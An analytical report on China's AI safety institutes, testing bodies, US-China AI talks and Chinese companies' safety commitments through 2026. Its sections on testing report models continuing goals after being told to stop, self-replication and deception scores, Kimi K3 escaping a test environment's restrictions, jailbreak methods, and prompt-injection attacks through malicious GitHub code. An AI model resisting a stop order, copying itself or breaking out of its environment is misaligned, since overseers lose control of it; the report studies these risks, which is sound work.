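On 20 May 2025, Britain and China held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI, in Beijing. Sun Xiaobao, who heads the Foreign Ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, according to Concordia AI. The British team included officials from the science and technology department, to which the British institute belongs. If Sheehan's informants are right that the planning commission is CnAISDA's parent body, the parent bodies of both institutes were represented. CnAISDA itself was not listed as a participant.

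The dialogue with the United States is at a higher level and is run by a different body. Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's Foreign Ministry then announced that the two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* explains that the talks would end a two-year gap. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as terrorist groups.

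On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, for trade talks in New York, and the two teams also discussed AI, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that China's commerce ministry described this as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, led by He and Bessent. Economic officials lead the dialogue because it grew out of tariff negotiations; scientists would have had a stronger claim to lead one about safety testing.

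Xi then made a state visit to the United States. Afterwards, Xinhua announced that the two countries would hold another round of talks in November and open a channel for reporting AI incidents, but its report, *Urgent* (2026), gives no further details. As of 17 November, that round had not taken place, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

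The incident channel would suit CnAISDA better than the other parts of these arrangements. If American officials warned that a Chinese model had escaped a test environment and was copying itself between servers, somebody in Beijing would have to judge quickly whether the warning made technical sense, and some of the association's members could do that. But the channel would also need somebody on duty overnight with the authority to wake a minister, and CnAISDA has no known duty staff and no such authority.

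Before the talks began, Sheehan expected Bessent's counterpart to be He. Sheehan suggested the internet regulator for discussions of mandatory testing, the planning commission for general AI policy and the science ministry for the long-term course of the technology. Sheehan did not propose CnAISDA for any of these jobs, and described it as not really equivalent to the British or American institute. Asia Society's analysts see more of a role for it. They want both governments to find a way to draw on bodies such as CnAISDA, and regard its leading members as the most likely source of working-level expertise and trust.

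People close to the association can influence the talks without having a seat at them. On 12 May, just before the summit, Xiao Qian recommended that the two countries set up ways to communicate about AI incidents. Xiao is a vice dean of Xue's institute and deputy director of the Tsinghua security centre that co-hosted the association's meeting in July. In September the presidents agreed to something very similar. A scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai made much the same suggestion two days after Xiao, so the idea was in circulation and Xiao cannot take sole credit. Still, Xiao's recommendation is a better example of influence than anything the association has done under its own name.

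The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is further from CnAISDA's reach, because its members are states. China proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries founded it in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among them. CnAISDA held its closed-door evening at the same conference two days later, but reports of the founding don't mention CnAISDA.

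The new organisation may take over part of the association's agenda. CnAISDA's founding initiative included help for developing countries. Caixin Global reports that Xi has now promised those countries 5,000 training places over five years and regional centres for using AI, and the new organisation is the official body for that work. That leaves CnAISDA with a narrower agenda of extreme risks, safety tests and talks with the countries that build frontier models. Few of those countries seem likely to join a Chinese-led organisation.

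### An American restriction on one founder

Contact with the United States is further complicated because the US government added one of the eight founders, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, to its Entity List in March 2025. Analysts at Asia Society think the listing would make it awkward for the academy to take part in the official talks. Asia Society attributes the decision to the Biden administration, but Trump had been in office for two months by then.

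The listing is a bigger problem for a network than it would be for a single institute. Suppose American officials wanted to share an unpublished test that shows whether a model can break into a power company's computers. If they gave it to CnAISDA as a body, their lawyers would have to ask whether the academy would see it, and whether that counted as a banned transfer of technology. They could avoid this by dealing with one other member, but then the network would no longer give foreigners a single point of contact, which is its main attraction for them.

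The rule applies to organisations under American jurisdiction, so the British and Singaporean institutes have more freedom. The association has kept the academy as a member. Nobody from the academy was among the named speakers at the July 2026 meeting, but the same was true of most other founders, so this is not evidence that the listing kept it away.

### A gain for scientists, a diplomatic front or a seed

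Observers disagree about how significant this is. Optimists see CnAISDA as a gain for scientists who fear a catastrophe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's memo calls it "China's own AI safety institute" and notes that three of its leaders, Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, have warned that superhuman AI could be deadly. The memo also cites Xi's speech at WAIC in July 2026, in which he called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response.

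If the optimists are right, the scientists should get a better hearing, official language should move towards their concerns, and money and staff should follow. The first two have happened to some extent. The 2025 plenary discussed extreme risks on one of China's most prominent stages, and President Xi now speaks publicly about losing control of AI. But his government had adopted the principle of human control in 2023, before the association existed, and scientists such as Yao already had access to officials. CnAISDA may have amplified a change that was already under way. Money and staff, which would be the most convincing sign, have not followed.

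A more cynical view is that CnAISDA is a diplomatic front, and Sheehan's account of its origins gives this some support. He writes that in 2024 foreign experts told China it would need a safety institute even to be considered for an invitation to the new international network. Scientists who cared about safety then began to press the government for one. The government may therefore have mostly wanted the invitation, even if the scientists were sincere. CnAISDA's English-only website and frequent foreign guests are consistent with this view.

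McGuire goes further in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, arguing that Beijing would not negotiate on AI safety in good faith. That would explain why a state might create a safety body and then not fund it, but his argument is about the government's diplomacy and isn't evidence of what the association's members want.

If CnAISDA were a front, it should work mainly before foreign audiences, do little at home and appear wherever the government wants to look responsible. Its record matches the first two expectations but not the third. China sent diplomats and economic officials to the meetings where a show of concern would have mattered most, and did not publicly include the association. A focus on foreign scientists and think tanks, who are easier to impress than negotiators, could explain that absence, but not why the head of CAICT warned a largely domestic conference about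 weapons of mass destruction. The simplest explanation is that the government approved CnAISDA for a diplomatic purpose, which mattered less once the United States became less interested in safety institutes, and that the scientists kept using it for their own purposes.

AI Frontiers takes a more patient view of CnAISDA, calling it "potentially a kernel of important things to come". After the Party promised an AI safety supervision system in 2024, many observers expected an institute that would test models domestically. CnAISDA is instead a platform for talking to foreigners. On this view, it could still grow into such an institute, and a domestic role would be stronger evidence that Chinese leaders take frontier risks seriously than any speech would be.

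This interpretation is the easiest to check, because if the association were growing, one would expect to see a secretariat, a budget, a website in Chinese and eventually a mandate to test models. None had been reported by mid-2026. The best evidence of growth is the shift from general speeches in 2025 to testing methods and standards in 2026, together with Tsinghua's statement that the association will promote research on frontier safety evaluation. Both are consistent with the association becoming more serious, but neither requires funding.

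Asia Society suggests that talks with the United States might push Beijing to concentrate the testing of frontier models in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give those members more power. That would improve Chinese safety work, but it might do little for the association itself, since the authority and money would go to the chosen laboratories.

Domestic duties have so far gone to bodies that already have power. The internet regulator is responsible for mandatory testing, and Sheehan reports that over roughly two years it has widened its attention from political content to AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of AI agents. Its standards committee has a new working group on AI safety, which he expects to become central to how the state handles frontier risks. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly build a comprehensive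 system for preventing and controlling AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). CnAISDA could get a share of that work only if one of these agencies gave up some of its own or the planning commission paid for something new.

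## The institutes and state bodies that test Chinese models

CnAISDA has no known staff, so the people who test Chinese models for dangerous abilities work elsewhere, many of them at three state-backed organisations: the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy. These organisations have published tests for several of the dangers that Andrew Yao and his colleagues warned about, but none is known to have the right to examine a model before its release. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does get early access, which it uses mainly to enforce content rules.

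### Beijing-AISI

Several bureaus of Beijing's city government set up Beijing-AISI on 3 September 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Zeng Yi directs it, and his deputy, Wei Kai, also runs CAICT's AI research institute. Liu Chao Lab, a group at Beijing Normal University, describes Beijing-AISI as a "new type of research and development institution" under the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology. Such institutions usually combine public money with other income and can hire more freely than older state institutes. The lab lists many academic and company partners but gives no budget or headcount for Beijing-AISI.

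*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 language models from Chinese and American developers. Twenty of its 21 authors list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation, but only one lists it alone. Eighteen also belong to a laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor. Twenty list the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, which the Institute of Automation leads, according to Liu Chao Lab's *The Beijing Key Laboratory of AI Safety and Super Alignment was established*.

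This author list suggests that Beijing-AISI borrows most of its researchers, although it isn't a staff record. It also shows why counting China's safety institutes exaggerates their capacity, since one researcher can be listed under three or four of them. In March 2026, the city added another body, a testing centre for data and AI security, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Data & AI Security Testing Center Inaugurated* (2026).

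Tong and colleagues divided AI risks into 94 types in 20 groups. Seven groups cover basic safety, such as privacy, hate speech and whether an AI agent accepts interruption. Five cover newer concerns, including robots, scientific research and catastrophic risks, and the other eight cover particular fields, such as medicine and finance. The researchers gave the models test prompts, then used five "jailbreak" methods, which disguise a request to get past a model's safeguards. They measured how often the models produced unsafe output.

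Anthropic's Claude models did best overall, with the DeepSeek and GPT families close behind. Meta's Llama models looked safe when the researchers made harmful requests directly, but their failure rate rose severalfold or more under jailbreaks. Nearly all the models did well on the basic content and industry tests, but much worse on the tests covering agents, science, robots, social manipulation and existential risk. In some agent tasks, models kept pursuing a goal after a human had told them to stop.

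Tong and colleagues suspect that developers have trained their models on the familiar types of harmful request and have had less practice with the newer risks. That is plausible, and a good argument for an institute that tests for risks beyond content. Their evidence for a trade-off between ability and safety is weaker. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 tuned for long reasoning was less safe than the ordinary version, but Google's Gemini models became safer on basic content from one generation to the next.

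### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with government backing and builds its own large models, including the InternLM family. It therefore has engineers who have trained large models and the computing power to run them, both of which Beijing-AISI would have to get from elsewhere. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) calls the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable institution in China for evaluating frontier AI. The laboratory also runs OpenCompass, a widely used platform for comparing models.

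In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a method for deciding how dangerous a model is and what its developer should do about it. An assessor first asks where people will use the model, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible. For self-replication, in which an AI agent copies itself to other computers without permission, the setting might be a company's cloud servers, the source of the threat is the agent itself, and the ability is copying its own files and getting them to run on another machine.

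The assessor then sets a red line, which marks an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line, which gives early warning that a model could contribute to one. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, and its developer can release it with routine monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen safeguards and restrict the model's use. In the red zone, the developer should suspend development or release until it has reduced the risk. The framework is guidance, so a developer with a model in the red zone would decide for itself whether to stop.

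That July the laboratory applied the method to 18 models and found that none crossed a red line. It published the results as Shanghai AI Lab (2025), *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Eight of the models were Chinese, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and the rest were American or French. Concordia AI ran the biology and chemistry tests.

| Risk area | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
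| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biology and chemistry | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

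The tests varied a lot in how closely they resembled the danger. For self-replication, the researchers asked agents to keep an online service running as demand changed, and watched whether the agents copied themselves without being told to. For biology, they asked models to find mistakes in laboratory procedures and measured their knowledge of hazardous material. A model can do well on such questions and still be little help to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, so the testers wanted a more detailed study before drawing firmer conclusions. They also found that newer models had worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion.

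In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which added 13 newer models, eight of them from six Chinese developers. It updated five of the seven risk areas but left out collusion and, more seriously, biology and chemistry, where the earlier team had been least able to give reassurance. Its overview also lists no green, yellow or red zones, so readers can't easily tell whether the newer models had moved closer to a red line.

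Some of the new tests were more useful than a zone would have been. In one, the researchers exposed agents to malicious code from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. At first, attacks succeeded 82 to 95 per cent of the time across all ten models tested. After the researchers added a reminder to treat outside code as potentially unsafe, the success rate fell to about 3 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 21 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. For the six Chinese models it was still between 60 and 89 per cent. An institute with good access to Chinese developers could show them a result like this and retest their models after they had tried to fix the problem.

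The researchers also let agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where some rewrote their own instructions. They gave one agent's rewritten instructions to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The attacks succeeded less often than before, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the amount of discussion about security on the site. This result is weaker than it looks, because for two of the models the improvement was only one attack out of 30.

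These findings also become outdated quickly. Liu and colleagues included only models available by the end of January 2026. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). So the green ratings from 2025 are weak evidence about the Chinese models people use now.

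### CAICT

CAICT began testing AI years before the other two. It belongs to the industry ministry and has carried out third-party AI evaluations since 2018, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. It also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, whose members include many of the companies it would like to test. These companies have a reason to take part because a good score helps them sell their products.

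CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark in April 2024. The first version included unusual tests, such as whether a model's output contained demands for power or hostility to humanity. The published results for 2025 were narrower. An update that May covered only hallucination, meaning false output presented as fact. All 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10 per cent, according to *ChinAI #343*, an issue of Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese.

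In July 2025 CAICT also assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and two from DeepSeek. The testers looked for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malware. They asked the models to write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code. CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

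Concordia AI reports that in misuse tests, non-experts got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more sophisticated attempts to get around their safeguards, and resisted only 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose.

CAICT named the three developers, but most of the results it reports are anonymous, as Ding (2026) points out in *ChinAI #351*. For example, it wrote that harmful output from an unnamed "domestic reasoning large model" had risen by 200 per cent under attack. A hospital choosing between Chinese models could learn from this that some are easy to abuse, but not which ones to avoid.

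The anonymity probably helps CAICT stay on good terms with the industry. Companies that expected to fail publicly might not volunteer for the next round, and CAICT would learn less. This argument is weaker for the 15 coding models, which are open-source, so anyone can download and test them without the developer's permission. An institute that answered to the public or to buyers would have had good reason to name the two high-risk models.

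CAICT widened its tests again in February 2026 with AI Safety Benchmark 2.0. The new version covers AI agents, risks in particular industries and "frontier safety", which includes deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT then invited companies to register for tests in June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publish results. The announced categories included coding models, smartphones with AI features and platforms for building models.

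Concordia AI noted that these categories covered only part of the new benchmark, and in April it was unclear when CAICT would test for all the frontier risks. The first results of 2026 were for AI agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Beijing-AISI's researchers found something similar, which is a reason to worry about a testing system built around harmful content.

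### The state's own route

After the Third Plenum promised an AI safety supervision system, the Politburo held a study session in April 2025 and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Study sessions set a direction for officials but don't create agencies or budgets.

The three tasks need different kinds of people. Monitoring needs engineers who test models regularly, and the three institutes can supply them. A warning is useful only if someone is required to report bad results and an official is required to read them. An emergency response needs someone who can order a company to withdraw a model or a cloud provider to shut it down, and no research institute can give such orders.

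China has shown that it can do some of this for ordinary cybersecurity. On 5 February 2026, the industry ministry issued an early warning through its vulnerability database about OpenClaw, an AI agent that spread rapidly early that year. The national computer emergency team issued a warning in March, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after the craze for keeping these agents. CAICT researchers helped find and fix a flaw in the software, Beijing-AISI released a tool for checking it, and the standards committee TC260 drafted a guide to using it safely.

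The institutes and the state both acted quickly and usefully, but China already had emergency teams and procedures for this kind of problem. It is much less clear who would act if a laboratory found that a new model could help someone make a pathogen.

TC260 may come to matter more than any of the institutes, because it writes the technical standards that regulators can rely on. On 20 March 2026 it created a working group for AI safety, which took over most of this work from a group that also dealt with subjects such as quantum computing. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the new group. One of its four vice-chairs is Wei Kai, who links the group to CAICT and Beijing-AISI. The other three come from the national computer emergency team, a police research institute and a state centre that evaluates the security of information technology.

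The three testing bodies are already represented in the working group by two people, alongside officials who handle security. In some ways this arrangement is better than CnAISDA, because the working group has a job the state needs done. At its first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou asked members to anticipate frontier risks and to explore ways for countries to recognise each other's test results.

The priorities that TC260 published four days later were more ordinary:

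- classifying AI applications by their level of risk;
- assessing how mature an organisation's security practices are;
- the safety of chatbots that imitate people;
- the safety of AI agents;
- safety guardrails;
- data security and personal information.

None of the priorities mentions loss of control or biological weapons, though work on agents could include loss of control. These were only the most urgent tasks, and Concordia AI expected a fuller plan later.

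Other regulators have adopted official language closer to the scientists' concerns. The CAC's safety framework of September 2024 included the possibility of a future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with people for control. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents. According to The Straits Times, the guidelines require developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. The agencies also listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to leave final decisions to users.

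On 13 July 2026, one of the industry ministry's research centres began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark for generative AI. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that it will measure content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will cover 31 risks in five categories. The technical standard for generative AI that TC260 published in February 2024 also lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", so the new benchmark may be a way to automate checks that companies already have to pass.

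It is also odd that the ministry needed another benchmark five months after CAICT, which it oversees, had released one with a section on frontier risks. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry wanted a standard platform for compliance. A single platform might well be cheaper for companies than several overlapping tests. But if companies had to use this one and could ignore CAICT's, their safety teams would spend their time on hallucinations and privacy.

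In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was still asking for an AI security supervision platform to monitor risks and give early warnings, 17 months after the Politburo had called for much the same thing. China Daily's summary of his article mentions political rumours, cyberattacks, espionage and data leaks, but not AI escaping human control. If China builds the platform, the security services may have more say than Yao or Zeng over which risks it monitors.

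### How close this comes to a national institute

Triolo, a contributor to the Asia Society's collection on WAIC 2026, thinks foreigners who ask where China's AI safety institute is may be asking the wrong question. He sees a network in which Shanghai builds the testing tools while Beijing's researchers work out which risks to test for and how to govern them. He is right that the expertise exists. A foreign scientist who wanted to compare methods for testing self-replication could talk to capable people in Shanghai, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that they work for a laboratory rather than an institute.

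The network is much less suited to finding out whether the next Chinese model is dangerous, mainly because of limited access to models before release. The Shanghai laboratory chose its models from those already available, and CAICT's coding tests used open-source ones. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal authority to demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. The British and American institutes can't demand access either, but the American one signed agreements on research and testing with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. No comparable agreement between a Chinese institute and a Chinese developer is publicly known.

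Testing before release matters especially in China because many of its leading models are open-weight, or free to download, and developers can't recall them if testers later find a dangerous ability. There is little public evidence of such testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released by mid-September 2026 and found published safety results for 31. Only nine of those had results by the day of launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Companies may have tested more models privately, but outsiders can't check this.

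The developer Z.AI has begun to work more closely with safety researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., November 2026) sets out an approach to managing the risks of open-weight models. Five of its contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.AI. Z.AI's involvement is promising because people inside a company can test a model before anyone else has it. But writing a framework together doesn't give Concordia AI a right to see Z.AI's next model.

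None of the three institutes is fully independent of the industry it tests. The Shanghai laboratory builds models that compete with the ones it assesses. CAICT answers to a ministry that wants Chinese AI companies to grow, and Beijing-AISI answers to a city bureau with a similar interest. Triolo defends the laboratory by arguing, correctly, that building models teaches people how to test them. The British institute also belongs to a department that promotes technology, but it doesn't sell models of its own, so its staff have less at stake in how domestic companies do.

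Companies need approval from the CAC, but not from the institutes, to launch a public chatbot. Outside checks on more dangerous abilities remain largely optional. Chinese standards allow developers to commission safety assessments from third parties, according to The Straits Times, and the government has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Graylin and colleagues say that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance. If so, they will do little testing beyond what regulators require, particularly while advanced chips are scarce. Several people in the industry told Graylin that American chip restrictions left them with fewer resources for testing. They have an obvious interest in making that argument, though large-scale testing does use a lot of computing power.

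Catastrophic risk gets a very different share of attention depending on who designs the tests:

| Tests or plans | Main categories | Categories aimed at catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | 7 | All 7, though the collusion test concerned fraud |
| Beijing-AISI, 2026 | 20 | 1 by name, or 3 counting agents and dangerous science |
| CAICT Benchmark 2.0, 2026 | 6 | 1 |
| TC260 working group's priorities, 2026 | 6 | None by name |
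| Industry ministry's new benchmark, 2026 | 6 | None by name |

Counting categories is a crude measure, because one category may contain ten questions and another ten thousand. It also leaves out how often anyone runs the tests. Still, the counts show fairly clearly that researchers who choose their own subjects give considerable space to catastrophic risks, and that the closer a test is to being mandatory for companies, the less space it gives them. CAICT analysts wrote in November 2025 that foreign tests emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

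Together, these bodies do perhaps half of what the advocates wanted. They can design serious tests, run them on Chinese and foreign models, and discuss the methods with scientists abroad. But none of them is responsible for examining each new frontier model before release and telling the government whether it is safe.

China could fix much of this without founding a new institution. Zhou's working group could write tests for biological misuse or loss of control into a national standard, and the CAC could then ask for the results before it approves a model. An early draft of TC260's technical standard for generative AI mentioned AI deception and the production of biological weapons as long-term risks. But when the committee began turning the document into a more authoritative national standard in 2024, the first draft left out both risks.

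## What Chinese AI companies promised and what they set up

No Chinese company is known to have adopted the one-third target or the lower ones that Zhang Ya-Qin and Kai-Fu Lee proposed. Instead, on 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed a list of general promises, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that CAICT manages. The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI), ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, and DeepSeek, which appears in one English translation as "DeepQuest". Moonshot was not among the 17.

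### Six promises and no budget

| Subject | What the companies promised | Staff or money |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Put one person in charge of AI safety, set risk limits and manage risks from development to use | Specialised teams, no size given |
| Testing | Have experts attack each model before its release or update | Expert testers, no number given |
| Data | Look for poisoned training data and protect users' data | Not mentioned |
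| Infrastructure | Test hardware and software for weaknesses and prepare for incidents | Not mentioned |
| Transparency | Publish safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Not mentioned |
| Research | Study the risks of new uses such as AI agents and robots, and share the findings | Not mentioned |

Two of the six promises concern staff and none concerns money. Concordia AI summarises the promise on organisation as a pledge to allocate resources to safety teams, which is fair, since a team costs money. But a company with 1,000 researchers could keep that promise by appointing a safety team of three.

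The promises on data and infrastructure are ordinary information security, which these companies need anyway. The companies agreed to focus their testing on general reasoning and on uses such as education, healthcare, finance and law, and did not mention biological weapons. The research promise is closest to what Andrew Yao and his colleagues wanted, because it covers "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents.

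Singer (2025) points out in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the alliance's 2019 and 2020 recommendations formed the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If that happened again, the safety teams that companies promised voluntarily could become a legal requirement, perhaps with a minimum size.

CAICT followed up by asking signatories to submit details of their safety teams and test data by 15 March 2025. That July, 18 companies disclosed a total of 43 practices, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on how industry manages AI safety. That is an average of just over two practices per company, compared with six commitments in the document. The disclosures covered how companies organise their safety teams, attack their own models and respond to emergencies. The number of signatories had risen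 to 22 by January 2026, but CAICT's report gives no headcount or budget for any of them.

CAICT acknowledges that these teams can have little power. It reports that in large companies, AI safety usually belongs to one business unit, although the work also involves the legal, IT and research departments. A small department struggles to get a large company to act. For example, a safety researcher who finds a dangerous flaw the week before a launch may have to persuade three other departments to delay it.

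### The reissue of July 2025

CAICT and three other members of CnAISDA presented a new version of the commitments at the association's plenary in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) adds a seventh commitment, on international cooperation, public education and training in AI skills. Its revised promise on research now covers the misuse of advanced AI in high-risk settings, which could include weapons.

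The new version is weaker on loss of control, because the drafters removed the passage on bias, discrimination and uncontrollable elements in agents and robots. AI Frontiers describes the changes as putting slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks, which is right about misuse but not about loss of control. The new version still doesn't specify a number of staff or an amount of money.

AI Frontiers also noted that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from this second round. Its absence probably means less than it seems to, because the text CAICT published lists no company signatories. The text is issued in the name of CnAISDA's members, none of which is a company, and CAICT said it would work with the firms that had signed in order to put the framework into practice. DeepSeek had signed in 2024, and there is no report that it withdrew.

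In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, also led by the alliance, according to Concordia AI.

### The Seoul commitments

Companies that signed the international commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024 agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and publish a safety framework explaining what they would do if a model crossed one. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Companies that signed the Chinese commitments agreed only to define "realistic" risk baselines. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the Chinese government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic.

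Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, although the organisers had approached others. Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories by early 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had not signed by November of that year, according to a comparison of eight developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of AI.

Accounts differ on whether Zhipu has kept its promise. In July 2025 the company told the institute that it had published its safety framework and was putting it into practice, and in November the institute listed it as having done so. Between those dates, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their promises. Both accounts can be true if Zhipu had published a framework but not yet done what it describes. The AI Frontiers report appears to be the latest available assessment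 of the other two Chinese signatories. Z.AI staff helped Concordia AI write an open-weight framework in November 2026, but that framework is a method for any developer, so it doesn't show whether Z.AI has kept its own promise.

The Chinese companies did lag behind their American competitors in publishing frameworks. All five American companies in the institute's comparison had published one, but only Z.AI had among the three Chinese companies. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

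### ByteDance's new team

The most specific promise of resources came in October 2026 from Seed, ByteDance's AI research unit. Seed set up a department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness under Yan Lin, who reports to Seed's head, Wu Yonghui, according to TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026). Its staff will write rules for how models should behave, train models to follow them, test for dangerous abilities and monitor risks, including those from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Nearly all of this work is AI safety research in the narrow sense. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) reports that the Shanghai newspaper The Paper called the department the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier laboratory.

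Seed advertised for ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, California. It promised the team computing power and research resources comparable to those of its frontier-model teams, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). ByteDance is also moving its existing Responsible AI team and some people who worked on chat into the department. Nobody has published how many are transferring, so the department's total size is unknown.

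How much this is worth depends on what ByteDance means by "comparable", which it has not said. The invented company used earlier spends 4 billion yuan on R&D, which comes to 1 million in pay and 3 million in computing and other support per researcher. If it gave ten new safety researchers the same support per person, they would cost 40 million yuan including pay, a modest start at 1 per cent of R&D. If the ten together got as much support as a 300-person model team, they would cost 910 million, or about 23 per cent, which is fairly close to the one-third called for.

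In August, ByteDance reportedly created a separate AI data and safety department, which does little safety research. The department is on the same level as Seed, and its head, Wang Yinglei, used to run platform responsibility and live streaming at TikTok, according to 魏 (2026), in *字节成立AI数据与安全部门*. The alignment team is one level down, inside Seed, whose models it is supposed to check. That gives its researchers early access to the models but makes it harder for them to overrule the people building them.

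### What other companies disclose

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Z.AI and ByteDance are not known to have published what they spend on AI safety, either in yuan or as a share of R&D. Their published work shows only that some people there do such research. Staff at Alibaba's research academy wrote a paper in January 2025 on using debates between two strong models to help a weaker one supervise them. Tencent's Zhuque Lab built a tool that finds security flaws in AI software, though this is closer to cybersecurity than to AI safety.

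Chinese companies rarely publish how much computing power they use for safety, and the best public figure, from Huawei, is largely for political content control. In September 2025 Huawei announced that it had used 1,000 of its Ascend chips to retrain DeepSeek's R1 model, without DeepSeek's involvement, so that the model would avoid politically sensitive topics and toxic speech and would not help with crime. The new version blocked nearly all political content in ordinary use but only about 40 per cent when users disguised their requests, according to Business Today (2025).

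American companies are not much more open about their safety staff. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked seven developers how many technical employees worked mainly on safety, and only xAI gave numbers. That December, the institute's expert reviewers graded eight companies in its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Safety staff, July 2025 | Safety framework grade | Overall grade |
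|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Did not answer the survey | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Several teams, no number | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Did not answer the survey | C+ | C |
| xAI | Four | D+ | D |
| Z.AI | Confidential | D- | D |
| Meta | Did not answer the survey | D+ | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not answer the survey | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not in the survey | F | D- |

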